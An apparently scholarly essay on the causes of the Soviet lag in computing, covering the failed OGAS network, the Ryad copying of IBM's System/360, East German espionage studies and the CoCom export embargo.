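The same conflict of interests arose on a much larger scale when Soviet scientists proposed to run the whole economy through a computer network. In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, a 2009 paper, the historian Benjamin Peters credits the military engineer Anatolii Kitov with what appears to be the first proposal anywhere for a national civilian computer network. Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, worked until his death in 1982 on a far more ambitious scheme, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS.

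In Glushkov's proposed network, regional computer centres would collect and process economic data and send them to the planners. Moscow would have central command, but any two authorised users could communicate directly. The state would still make decisions by plan rather than by price. Computer models would help planners predict where the economy would settle, and Glushkov hoped perhaps to add electronic money. On 1 October 1970, as Peters recounts in CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, to fund the network. The project did not get the money it needed.

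*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds, explains how such plans failed. Computerised decisions threatened officials at every level of the hierarchy. They repeatedly reviewed, revised and reorganised the proposals until the reform stopped. Without the reform, a national network no longer had a clear purpose.

The Soviet government founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963 to work out how computers could manage the economy. The institute had no building of its own for more than ten years and no computer until 1967, when it received a slow, unreliable Ural-14B and installed it in a local high school. The Ural was too weak for the institute's simulations, so the institute's first "network" linked it to a BESM-6 at the Leningrad branch.

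The armed forces were building their own network, and in the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open it to civilian use. The ministry replied that it already got as much money as it asked for, while the economists got none. "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money," it told them. The refusal made sense for the ministry, which could only lose by sharing.

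In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters compares OGAS with the ARPANET, the American research network that went online in 1969 and led to the internet. The American government funded the ARPANET, and researchers at different institutions collaborated on it. The Soviet projects failed amid unregulated competition between institutions. In an interview with Gershon, Peters summed this up as a success of "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists". He also rejected the idea that the Soviet state was too centralised, saying that in practice it was a field of "decentralized fiefdoms".

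Other accounts put more of the blame on the centre. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) attributes the failure to both excessive centralisation and opposition from some ministries. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* points to the design of OGAS, which was complex and rigidly directed, while Western networks of the time were deliberately flexible. These accounts can be reconciled, because Moscow controlled budgets and appointments closely enough that a project of this size could not go ahead without it, but not closely enough to make the ministries share their data and machines.

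Besides infighting, OGAS faced a shortage of computers. Lithuania had nine in 1968, and Soviet computer centres rarely had more than one machine each. Even if the Politburo had approved everything in 1970, building the computers and lines would have taken years. The network probably would not have improved planning much either. In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow remarked that Soviet officials collected extensive economic data but nobody had worked out how to make good use of it. OGAS would have given planners the same figures faster, including those that managers had reason to falsify.

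### Planning, neglect or secrecy

Central planning was in place throughout this history, so it cannot be the whole reason Soviet designers were close to the frontier in 1951 and far behind by the mid-1960s. The market for computers changed in that time. In the early 1950s the computer was a scientific instrument in both countries, used mainly by a few state laboratories. A planned economy could serve them fairly well, as it did in rocketry. By the mid-1960s the computer was also an office machine, with thousands of buyers who needed help using it, and the plan's incentives suited that market badly.

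The Soviet leadership was also slow to see that the computer had changed. Goodman calls its early view rational but short-sighted. Neither industry nor the armed forces felt a great need for general-purpose computers, and making them in quantity would have strained a weak electronics industry for little immediate benefit. Even the space programme, by his account, made do with very limited computing resources. Economic planners could have been natural customers for data processing, but into the 1950s there was serious ideological opposition to mathematical methods in planning, and so indirectly to using computers for it.

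The armed forces provide the best evidence that Soviet computing could have advanced faster. The first large commercial computer built with transistors went on sale in the United States in 1958, but the Soviet M-220, which also used transistors, did not appear until late 1964. The technical secrets of the transistor had spread quickly, and the Soviet military could insist on resources when it wanted them. Goodman concludes that the military could have had transistor computers more powerful than the M-220 before 1964 if it had pressed hard for them, though it could not have matched American products and service. Because the military knew what its American counterparts were doing, he infers that it deliberately chose not to press, but he cites no order or minute recording that decision.

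American companies, including IBM, also grossly underestimated how fast businesses would take up computers. But when orders came in, they had a strong incentive to fill them and to build what customers asked for next. A Soviet enterprise that wanted a computer could not get a factory to expand by placing an order. It had to wait for somebody near the top to change their mind, which took about a decade. The leaders' misjudgement was therefore itself a cause of the lag, and the planning system prolonged it.

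Secrecy and travel limits did separate damage. Western designs reached Soviet engineers mostly through technical journals, which Goodman considers much less effective than personal contact. Few Soviet specialists could travel, and political restrictions slowed the spread of foreign technology once it reached the country. Many trained computer specialists repeated work already done at home and abroad. In interviews that Curtis summarises, émigré scientists in the early 1980s recalled that Western results arrived late and often went to senior scientists first. According to Chan, excessive classification also kept military inventions out of civilian industry. The state later worried that anyone with a personal computer and a printer could produce banned literature, and it did not let individuals own personal computers until the Gorbachev years.

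In principle, a planned economy could have let its engineers travel and publish. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies, and their specialists had more contact with the West than Soviet specialists did. But secrecy explains the failures of design and diffusion better than those of service, and it does not explain why the Uzbek institute lacked air conditioning.

If early neglect had been the main cause of the lag, the lag should have narrowed after the leadership committed itself to Ryad in the late 1960s. Output did rise fast, and Goodman took the difference between the Ural-10 and Ryad as proof of how much central control could achieve when the leaders gave a project priority. But the mainframe lag stayed at seven to eight years, and repairs and software remained poor. More money and attention from the leadership mostly produced more machines, though this before-and-after comparison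 is rough because Soviet designers adopted IBM's architecture in the same years and the embargo stayed in force.

Goodman thought service might have improved if independent firms had sold repairs and programs to thousands of computer users in every ministry, but he did not expect the Party to allow such firms. The leaders had turned to computers partly in the hope of making the planned economy work better without reforming it, and if independent firms had succeeded in computing, people in other industries would have asked for them too.

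## Copying Western machines as an explanation

The switch to IBM's architecture could explain much of the lag, since a country that waits for a foreign machine before building its own will be late. This argument is hard to judge without knowing what the engineers copied, because different ways of copying a computer demand very different skills.

### What the Ryad engineers copied

A computer's architecture is everything about it that a program can detect, such as its instruction set, the format of its data and the way it addresses a disk or printer. Its circuits are the arrangements of transistors and wires that carry out the instructions. Its manufacturing process is the materials, machines and steps that turn silicon and metal into working circuits. An engineer can learn the architecture from the maker's manuals and the circuits by opening a chip, but can learn little from a finished chip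 about the furnace temperatures or the purity of the chemicals used to make it. Goodman similarly separates a product from its technology, which he defines as the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use it.

The bloc followed IBM's architecture closely. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), most of the first Ryad machines had the same instruction set and data format as the System/360. An unmodified IBM operating system worked on the East German ES-1040 and ran application programs without trouble. But Hungarian specialists failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020, and no Ryad model matched any single IBM machine in both arithmetic and memory. Two of the seven original models hardly belonged to the family. The Hungarian model followed a small French computer. The Czechoslovak model was a local design with some System/360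 features, which Goodman calls a political compromise to keep Czechoslovakia in the project.

Copying became much harder below the level of the architecture. Most System/360 processors carried out an instruction by looking up a stored sequence of more basic steps, called microcode, which moved data between the parts of the processor in the right order. IBM had written its microcode for the timing of its own components, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so CIA analysts judged it practically useless on Ryad machines. The analysts saw signs that the designers of the ES-1020 had tried to use it anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed. The ES-1020 was back at its factory in Minsk for redesign within two months of the first small batch. Soviet engineers eventually wrote their own microcode to reproduce what IBM's instructions did.

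The logic chips were based on a different American model. IBM had built the System/360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separately made transistors on one small base. Ryad designers used fully integrated circuits modelled on the 7400 series from Texas Instruments, a leading American chip maker. The Soviet version, the 155 series, had nominally the same performance and pin arrangement, so it could plug into the same socket. The circuit diagrams in early descriptions of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 were identical to the American ones.

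Soviet factories then ran into production problems. One transistor in this kind of circuit tends to saturate, which makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to exactly the part of the chip that needed it, which required precise control of the process. Soviet designers instead added another transistor to the circuit. Their chip matched the speed of the basic American one, but the high-speed American version was almost twice as fast. From this change, the analysts inferred that Soviet plants were five to seven years behind American ones in two key steps of chip-making.

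The ES-1050, one of the larger Soviet models, shows what could go wrong when designers departed from proven methods. They chose emitter-coupled logic, a very fast type of circuit that gives off a lot of heat, probably because Soviet plants could not make the ordinary type run fast enough. They mounted it on circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for the same number of components. Western engineers had written enthusiastically about multilayer boards but lost interest once factories found that each added layer led to more defective boards, and the Soviet designers may not have noticed this change. The ES-1050 was much slower than any American computer with the same type of circuit. Some customers' machines reportedly barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

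East German engineers did better with the ES-1040, which was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model. Its circuit boards did not seem to follow any Western design and came close to Western quality. The CIA analysts found the workmanship impressive but the design more elaborate than the machine needed.

Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, described Ryad as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later, Goodman preferred the term functional duplication. He argued that true reverse engineering would mean producing near-exact copies in quantity and at reasonable cost, perhaps even with interchangeable parts, and that nobody had done this with a major computer system.

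### Copying software

The bloc got the most direct use out of IBM's operating systems. Both main Ryad operating systems had all the major features of the IBM systems they were based on, but Western experts judged that adapting even these systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them.

The CIA analysts gave several reasons. Differences between the Soviet and American hardware caused a great many small faults. Young programmers found translating other people's code and manuals dull. Soviet teams could not easily learn from reading how to combine the parts of a large system and test the whole. They had studied System/360 software within a year or two of its release, but this did not prepare them to support thousands of users. They also kept IBM's commands and messages in English, which saved the programmers work but meant that some operators had to look up words in a dictionary.

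Ryad programmers made no significant improvements to the IBM systems. The analysts thought the Ryad teams had too few experts and did not fully understand why IBM had designed the software as it had. The analysts also expected copying to become harder, because IBM was moving more of its operating systems into secret microcode.

### Why the bloc chose IBM

V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project for Ryad, describes its origins in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. The 1966 economic plan called for a series of compatible computers and made Lebedev's institute the project leader. The institute wrote a report of about fifty pages on the idea but showed little enthusiasm. In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsin concluded that Soviet engineers should reproduce the foreign model exactly, so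 that foreign programs would run on the copy. In February officials offered Levin the job, with six months to produce a design.

Soviet officials also considered Western European alternatives to IBM. They hoped to work with French companies, since President Charles de Gaulle was steering France away from American leadership, but the French never made a workable proposal. Until the end of 1969, the Soviet government also considered buying licences from Britain's ICL or West Germany's Siemens, at lower prices than IBM's. The foreign currency was not available in time, and political conflicts made trade with the West unreliable.

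A great advantage of copying IBM was that anyone could obtain its documentation. IBM had to supply manuals and programs to users worldwide, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of the manuals. Bloc countries had legally bought small and medium System/360 computers, which came with software and access to SHARE, the main association of IBM users. According to Goodman, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on their programs.

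The East Germans were already building computers on IBM's architecture and argued for it within the bloc. The Ural-10 series had disappointed its users, so officials had little faith in another original family, while the System/360 was already selling in the thousands. Levin found it very convincing that companies in the United States, Britain and West Germany had also adopted IBM's architecture. The CIA's early memorandum *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that officials hoped to save time and money and to use IBM's large stock of programs.

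The time saving was smaller than planners expected, and the memorandum found the programme at least three years behind schedule. But the bloc learned to make fairly modern computers in quantity. Publishers who had considered 10,000 copies a large printing for a programming textbook now printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on Ryad. Machines in different countries could share disks, tapes and operating systems, an obvious attraction for the Warsaw Pact's armed forces. The vast library of application programs proved less useful because most sites had too little memory to run them and too few trained people to adapt them, and programs written for American businesses often did not suit Soviet ones.

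### The case for Soviet designs

Levin confirms that many designers disliked the plan. Scientists at Lebedev's institute were sceptical of both the System/360's design and the idea of software compatibility. Each designer thought his own second-generation machine still had plenty of potential. Bashir Rameev, who designed the Ural series, had come closest to a Soviet family of compatible computers, but his team in Penza was busy getting its machines into production and took little part in the discussions in Moscow.

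Rameev later told the historian Boris Malinovsky about sharp conflicts in 1969. Levin replies that only a few people were involved and that they disagreed about whether to follow IBM's design or ICL's. He argues that the two were so alike that the choice mattered little. Levin headed the pilot project and so had reason to play down the dispute, but if he is right about its subject, nobody was seriously proposing an all-Soviet family of computers by 1969. His point about similarity covers only the machines. An ICL licence might also have brought British engineers into Soviet factories, giving Soviet specialists the personal contact they lacked.

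The Soviet designs were also less independent than their defenders suggest. Goodman argues that the Ural-10 machines had more in common with IBM's 1400 series, which succeeded in 1960–61, than with the System/360, which appeared at about the same time as the Urals. The BESM-6 had many features of the British Atlas computer, and the Elbrus-1 seems to have followed a machine from the American company Burroughs. The Soviet designers borrowed ideas without trying to run foreign programs, so they gained no foreign software. According to Levin, nobody in the Soviet Union at the time was seriously trying to write a full set of original system software.

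Soviet engineers kept designing their own military and scientific machines alongside Ryad, which Goodman estimated took up only a fraction of the country's known computer-making capacity. Lebedev's institute was free to pursue its own ideas, but its Elbrus-1 took longer to reach series production than either Ryad series. This comparison favours the decision to copy IBM, although the Elbrus was a more ambitious machine than most of the Ryads. It does not show how a Soviet family of office computers, such as the Ural series, would have fared with the money Ryad received and the forty new factories planned for Ryad.

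The Ural-10 case also suggests that looser imitation could be quicker. Those machines went into production four or five years after the 1400 series, while Ryad went into production seven years after the System/360. But the resulting Ural machines were poorly suited to office work.

### How far behind a copier stays

A simple model separates the delay that copying makes unavoidable from any other delay. Suppose the leader releases a new generation every *G* years. The copier waits *w* years to see whether the new machine succeeds, then takes *c* years to reproduce it, so the first copy appears *w* + *c* years after the original.

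If *c* is no longer than *G*, the copier finishes each generation in time to start the next, and the lag stays at *w* + *c*. If *c* is longer than *G* and one team copies the generations in turn, each project starts late and the lag grows by *c* − *G* every time. After the team has copied *n* generations, the lag for the next is *w* + *c* + *n*(*c* − *G*). With *G* = 6, *w* = 2 and *c* = 7, the results are as follows.

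| Generation | Original appears | Copying starts | Copy appears | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | year 0 | year 2 | year 9 | 9 years |
| Second | year 6 | year 9 | year 16 | 10 years |
| Third | year 12 | year 16 | year 23 | 11 years |

The actual dates look better than this. The first Ryad entered production in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered the first System/360, and the main Soviet equivalents of the System/370 of 1970–71 were ready around 1978. Those dates fit a wait of about two years before copying began and five or six years of copying, so the copiers were only just keeping up with IBM's six-year cycle. They managed this partly by starting on Ryad-2 while factories were still struggling with the first series. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, and the dates would look much the same if the lag were growing by half a year each generation.

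The length of the wait depends on when the bloc decided to copy the System/360, and the sources differ. Holland (1974), in the American journal *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, recalled that a high official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, while the official history put it in December 1969. There was no wait by the first date, and a wait of nearly five of the seven years by the second. The 1969 date probably overstates the wait, since Levin's team had a design by the summer of 1967 and kept working from IBM's documents while officials argued.

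A Soviet team working on its own design would have saved the time spent waiting for a Western machine to copy, about two of the seven years on a middle estimate. It would still have needed years to build the machine, and late circuits and poor peripherals would have delayed it just as much. Copying set a minimum lag for the bloc, but central planning and weak chip-making account for much of the lag beyond that.

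Skipping a generation would stop the lag from growing. In the example, a team that ignored the second generation could start on the third in year 14 and finish in year 21, nine years after the original instead of eleven. But the country would keep building first-generation machines until year 21, when their design would be 21 years old. A team that copied each generation in turn would have had second-generation machines from year 16. Adding a second team to work in parallel would keep the lag at nine years without the long wait for new machines, but it would take twice as many engineers.

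### Chips and Zelenograd

Chips are harder to keep up with than mainframes because their generations are shorter. The centre of Soviet microelectronics was Zelenograd, a closed town near Moscow. In 1962, Joseph Berg and Philip Staros, two American engineers who had defected, met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to discuss plans for such a centre. Zelenograd's scientists largely copied American chips, and the armed forces were always their main customer.

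Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War* (2022), argues that copying was a mistake. "They succeeded in copying, but copying left them behind the curve," he says in Big Think's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, because Silicon Valley made such rapid progress. He gives a second cause in the same interview. Making chips is profitable only on a huge scale, and the Soviet Union lacked the advantages of the United States, which had a vast civilian market to fund further research, cheap labour in South-East Asia, and expertise in Europe and Japan.

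The model supports part of this argument. If a new generation of chips appears every two or three years and a copy takes four, a single team that copies every generation in turn falls further behind each time. Copying did keep Soviet microprocessors several years behind, but the lag showed no clear trend, so engineers must have skipped generations or worked on several at once.

Copying also cannot explain why Soviet plants produced so few chips. The redesign of the 155 series shows that engineers had the right circuit but could not make it the American way. A Soviet designer with an original circuit would have depended on the same masking and diffusion equipment. Miller's point about the market seems the stronger of the two, because civilian orders would have paid for the long production runs that raise a factory's yield. Copying itself did not prevent success, as Japanese makers of IBM-compatible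 computers showed.

Copying may have done more harm over time, because it gave engineers less practice in making original choices. Goodman thought Soviet specialists were repeating mistakes that Western specialists had already made, and they failed to improve on IBM's software. Both observations fit this explanation, but neither shows what the engineers would have learned without copying.

### What stolen information was worth in East Germany

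No one has measured what copying was worth to the Soviet economy. The closest study is *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which estimates the return East Germany got from the information its spies brought back from the West.

The records come from the Stasi, the East German Ministry for State Security. Its foreign intelligence database survived the fall of the regime by luck, according to a working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017). The database lists 189,725 scientific and technical items that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer. Glitz and Meyersson sorted the 2,000 most common keywords into sixteen industries. Of the 151,627 items they could place, 100,279 concerned computers, electronics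 and office machines.

They then compared this flow with total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For each industry they took the growth of output per worker and subtracted a third of the growth of capital per worker. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is

change in ln(*W*/*E*) = *ρ* × *S* + *η* × *P* − *θ* × ln(*W*/*E*) + industry effects + year effects

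where *W* and *E* are West and East German productivity and the change covers the next three years. *S* is the number of items received in the previous three years for each million euros of the industry's output. *P* is the difference between the two countries in patent applications relative to output, which stands in for their own research. The industry and year effects remove lasting differences between industries and events that affected all of them at once.

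A negative *ρ* means that more stolen information went with a narrower gap. The working paper's preferred estimate was −0.049. The flow of information typically varied by about 1.4 items per million euros, so an industry that received that much more narrowed the gap by about seven percentage points over three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a summary from an American technology-policy institute, reports that the published version puts the effect at 7.3 points.

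Glitz and Meyersson used two tests to address the concern that the Stasi may have sent spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. One used only information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, before anybody could know which industries would do well. The other used the sudden disappearance of informants, which reduced the information reaching East Germany for reasons that probably had little to do with its factories. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information was also unrelated to the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany used it.

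The main finding is that without espionage, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put West German productivity in 1989 at 2.9 times the East German level, an East German share of about 35 per cent. A 13.3 per cent fall would reduce that share to about 30 per cent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper found that the gap of 189 per cent would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, or only about 2 per cent on the scale of the later figure. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports a gap 9.5 per cent larger. The estimate also rose by more than half when the economists weighted industries by output instead of by number of workers.

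A few high-quality items produced most of the gain from espionage, which helped most in industries already close to the West German frontier. Computers and electronics were far from it, with output per worker in the West averaging about seven times the Eastern level. The working paper still estimates a large effect in that sector, where West German productivity was 416 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1989 and, by its estimate, would have been 562 per cent higher without espionage. The sector received about two-thirds of all the classified items, so the total effect could be large even if each item helped less than it would have in an industry nearer the frontier.

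Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information went on to apply for fewer patents. It is hard to say how much useful research was lost, because patents may be a poor guide to it in a planned economy. Frieling's master's dissertation, *Innovation Under Central Planning* (2021), compared patents with later productivity growth in sixteen East German industries from 1950 to 1989 and found no significant connection. In Glitz and Meyersson's study, the link between patents and productivity growth likewise disappeared once they allowed for how far behind each industry started.

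The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked in the Stasi archives, concluded that the espionage programme ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. The one-megabit memory chip supports that view. The optical company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip in November 1986, and informants delivered manufacturing technology for it in 1988. Macrakis says that espionage had by then reached its limits, as East Germany's ambitions turned to advanced computing. Meyersson makes a similar point on the website OODA Loop, describing espionage as "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

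## The Western embargo as an explanation

East Germany relied on spies partly because Western governments stopped their companies from selling it much of what its electronics industry wanted. Of the three causes usually given for the Soviet lag, only the embargo was imposed from outside. Some restricted goods got through for as long as it lasted, so its effect depends on which goods it kept out and what Soviet industry could have done with them.

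The Soviet Union was interested in American computers before the embargo began. According to Goodman, it tried to buy the documentation for ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in the United States in 1946, and later the machine itself.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 without a treaty. Members called it a gentlemen's agreement, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that anyone had ever written it down. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Low Countries. West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods, stayed outside but cooperated informally. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments.

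At first the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. Under the Battle Act, it could cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the East. It never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

The members kept three shared lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers. The industrial list had three grades of control. Members agreed not to sell goods in the strictest grade without special permission, limited the quantity of others, and sold the rest on condition that the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list had 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in March 1976.

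A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception, which every member had to approve. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions numbered in the thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. OTA's figures, which cover sales to all communist countries, are somewhat lower.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Value approved |
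|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | $214 million |

The remaining requests were still pending or had been withdrawn. Members refused fewer than one request in twenty-five, but that rate may understate the embargo's effect, because applicants withdrew some very large requests and companies that expected a refusal may never have applied. The requests withdrawn in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than all the sales that members approved that year. Computers made up at least half of the approved value in every year from 1973 to 1977, even excluding four very large approved sales that never took place.

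The United States made about half of the requests and raised most of the objections, including thirty of the thirty-one that led to refusals in 1977. The rules called for a decision within eighteen days, with extensions, but American reviews often took longer.

Each government enforced the rules under its own law. A member could override the committee by citing its national interest, but a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government did not submit an awkward case at all.

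The United States had a longer control list than its allies and claimed authority over American goods even after they had left the country. A French company that wanted to resell an American product to the East needed a new licence from Washington, just as an American seller did. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of CoCom's seventeen members with re-export controls. A buyer in a neutral country could therefore resell a German or Japanese machine to the Soviet Union, and the maker's government had no similar authority over the sale.

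### What the embargo covered in computing

Computers were among the most frequent entries on the industrial list. When officials considered an exception, they looked at the machine's technical specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether a country outside CoCom would sell something similar.

The main safeguard on a licensed sale was a signed statement in which the buyer promised to use the equipment only for the stated purpose. European businesspeople doubted that it worked. They found it hard to act against a buyer who broke the promise, and harder still to discover that a civilian machine was being used for military work. An American official conceded the point to OTA but said "it makes us feel good" to receive the signed statements.

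American policy could also be hard to predict. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and in April 1979 he reversed the decision. A French company got the contract. In that case the control caused the Soviet Union some delay and lost Sperry-Univac the sale.

In the later 1970s, after the Bucy Report of 1976, American officials shifted their attention from products to the knowledge needed to make them. The report came from a Defense Department task force led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, whose chips the Ryad designers had copied. The task force defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product, which is close to Goodman's definition. "Technology is not science and it is not products," it wrote. By this definition, selling a finished computer transferred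 less technology than selling a production line or training engineers to run one.

The Defense Department then drew up a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software and computer networks. This made the controls more logical but harder to apply. An official can check whether a computer exceeds a certain speed, but know-how spreads through manuals, training courses and conversations, and the same know-how is useful in civilian and military factories. Several of CoCom's European members objected that their laws let them control equipment but not knowledge.

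The Bucy task force argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be subject to some control, because their widespread use would increase the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models on general sale.

### What got through

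Some Western technology reached the Soviet Union legally. Gilbert notes that American officials scrutinised computer sales closely and that most computers in the Soviet Union came from Soviet or East European factories, so legal imports were never a large part of the total. But buyers of Western machines also gained access to manuals, software and the SHARE users' association. Goodman saw no effective way to keep IBM's software from the bloc, because IBM had thousands of installations worldwide and a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. Soviet specialists could also legally talk to Western colleagues at meetings and hire Western consultants.

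Legal access to Western technology had limits. CIA analysts reported in 1980 that Soviet officials had tried and failed to get a blanket licence for the operating software of IBM's newer machines, which would have spared them much of the work on Ryad-2.

Soviet intelligence sought technology that Soviet buyers could not get openly. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and technology and to improve Soviet production of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno write that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on foreign technology, some sixty of them at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. They set up dummy companies, bribed customs officials and placed agents in Western firms. A paper distributed by the Congressional Research Service (1982) adds that East European intelligence services also collected for Moscow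 and received part of their payment in Soviet weapons.

In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. His figure included information that intelligence officers had gathered openly. It also covered military technology of every kind, so it is weak evidence about computers in particular.

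Another CIA official, Jan Herring, said that the Soviet Union had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and producing microelectronics. The US Department of Defense also based its claim that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had halved on these acquisitions. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the department relied on the Farewell documents, which came from an insider in Directorate T. These were the KGB's own records, and a spy service has some reason to exaggerate its usefulness.

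Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that ministries, enterprises and intelligence departments competed for the same foreign products and often outbid one another. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries also sent requests for identical machines through several intelligence agencies at once.

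Western restrictions made good computers scarce, and the planning system worsened the shortage by giving ministries little reason to share them. In a country with an open market, each of these competing customers could have ordered a machine.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules concerned machine tools. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers more sophisticated than any the Soviet Union had made before. Investigators traced them to computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had supplied to a Leningrad shipyard earlier in the decade. The new propellers were quieter, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

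The paperwork had hidden the sale. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and its Norwegian counterpart listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. Between 1982 and 1984 the suppliers also updated and adjusted the software in Soviet facilities. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. The United States sanctioned both suppliers.

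The Soviet Union benefited greatly from this purchase, under unusually good conditions. One shipyard needed a small number of machines for one task, and the suppliers helped to keep them working. The yard did not have to copy the machines or spread them through the economy, where the use of imported technology usually stalled. General-purpose computing depended on thousands of sites and on factories that could make chips by the million, so a few successful deals could help it much less.

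### Estimates of the effect

Officials who worked on the embargo for years could not say how much it had delayed Soviet industry. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites the CIA economist James Noren, who recalled in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls. Noren wrote that the United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate and that the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

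The most specific estimate comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work. In 1978 he put the American lead to which controls on electronics had contributed at about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno report the estimate without a calculation, and its wording does not make clear whether the controls produced all of the lead or only part of it. Mountain was also judging a programme he had run. If the controls produced the whole lead, they could account for most of the lag in chips that the CIA measured in 1984, but at most five of the seven or eight years in mainframes.

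Philip Hanson, an economist who studied the Soviet Union's use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay them. His conclusion is a judgement from a broad survey, not a measurement, and it concerns weapons more than office computers. Hanson also blamed weak incentives in Soviet enterprises.

CIA analysts were more doubtful. In a 1986 report that Merton summarises, they judged that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one and that export controls were only "possibly" a factor. They put more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

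The agency's 1980 study of Ryad has the firmest evidence, because the analysts could compare Soviet and American designs directly. They concluded that technical information from IBM, both public and proprietary, had helped the Ryad designers more than studying IBM machines. If so, the restrictions on selling finished computers did little to stop the bloc from designing compatible ones. The finding does not extend to chip production, because IBM's manuals did not explain how to make a good chip.

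Merton suggests that the Soviet Union's hard lobbying against the embargo may be the strongest indirect evidence that it worked. Directorate T's large staff also suggests that it did. But this evidence shows only how much Soviet leaders wanted Western technology, and they had already misjudged the value of computers for a decade. They may also have expected imports to solve problems that only better management could.

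The timing also fits badly with the embargo being the main cause. The controls were most extensive in the early 1950s, when Soviet designers were close to the frontier, and the lag grew as the list got shorter and exceptions became more common. Even so, the later, shorter list could have done more harm than the earlier one. A team of a few dozen people could build a computer by hand in 1951, but by 1970 a competitive machine needed integrated circuits, which required specialised equipment that few countries made.

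### How much isolation Moscow imposed on itself

CoCom mainly restricted goods and allowed much of the personal contact between specialists. The Soviet government largely blocked that contact itself through travel limits and secrecy. Goodman writes that it chose to keep its distance from the international computer community, partly to build an independent industry in a strategic field. He judges that by doing so the Soviet Union denied itself many benefits that other countries enjoyed.

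West European countries had accepted close ties with American research, products and service. The embargo would have kept the Soviet Union from forming many such ties, but there is little sign that its leaders wanted them. Joint ventures, which spread knowledge through daily personal contact, were almost absent from Soviet computing before the 1970s.

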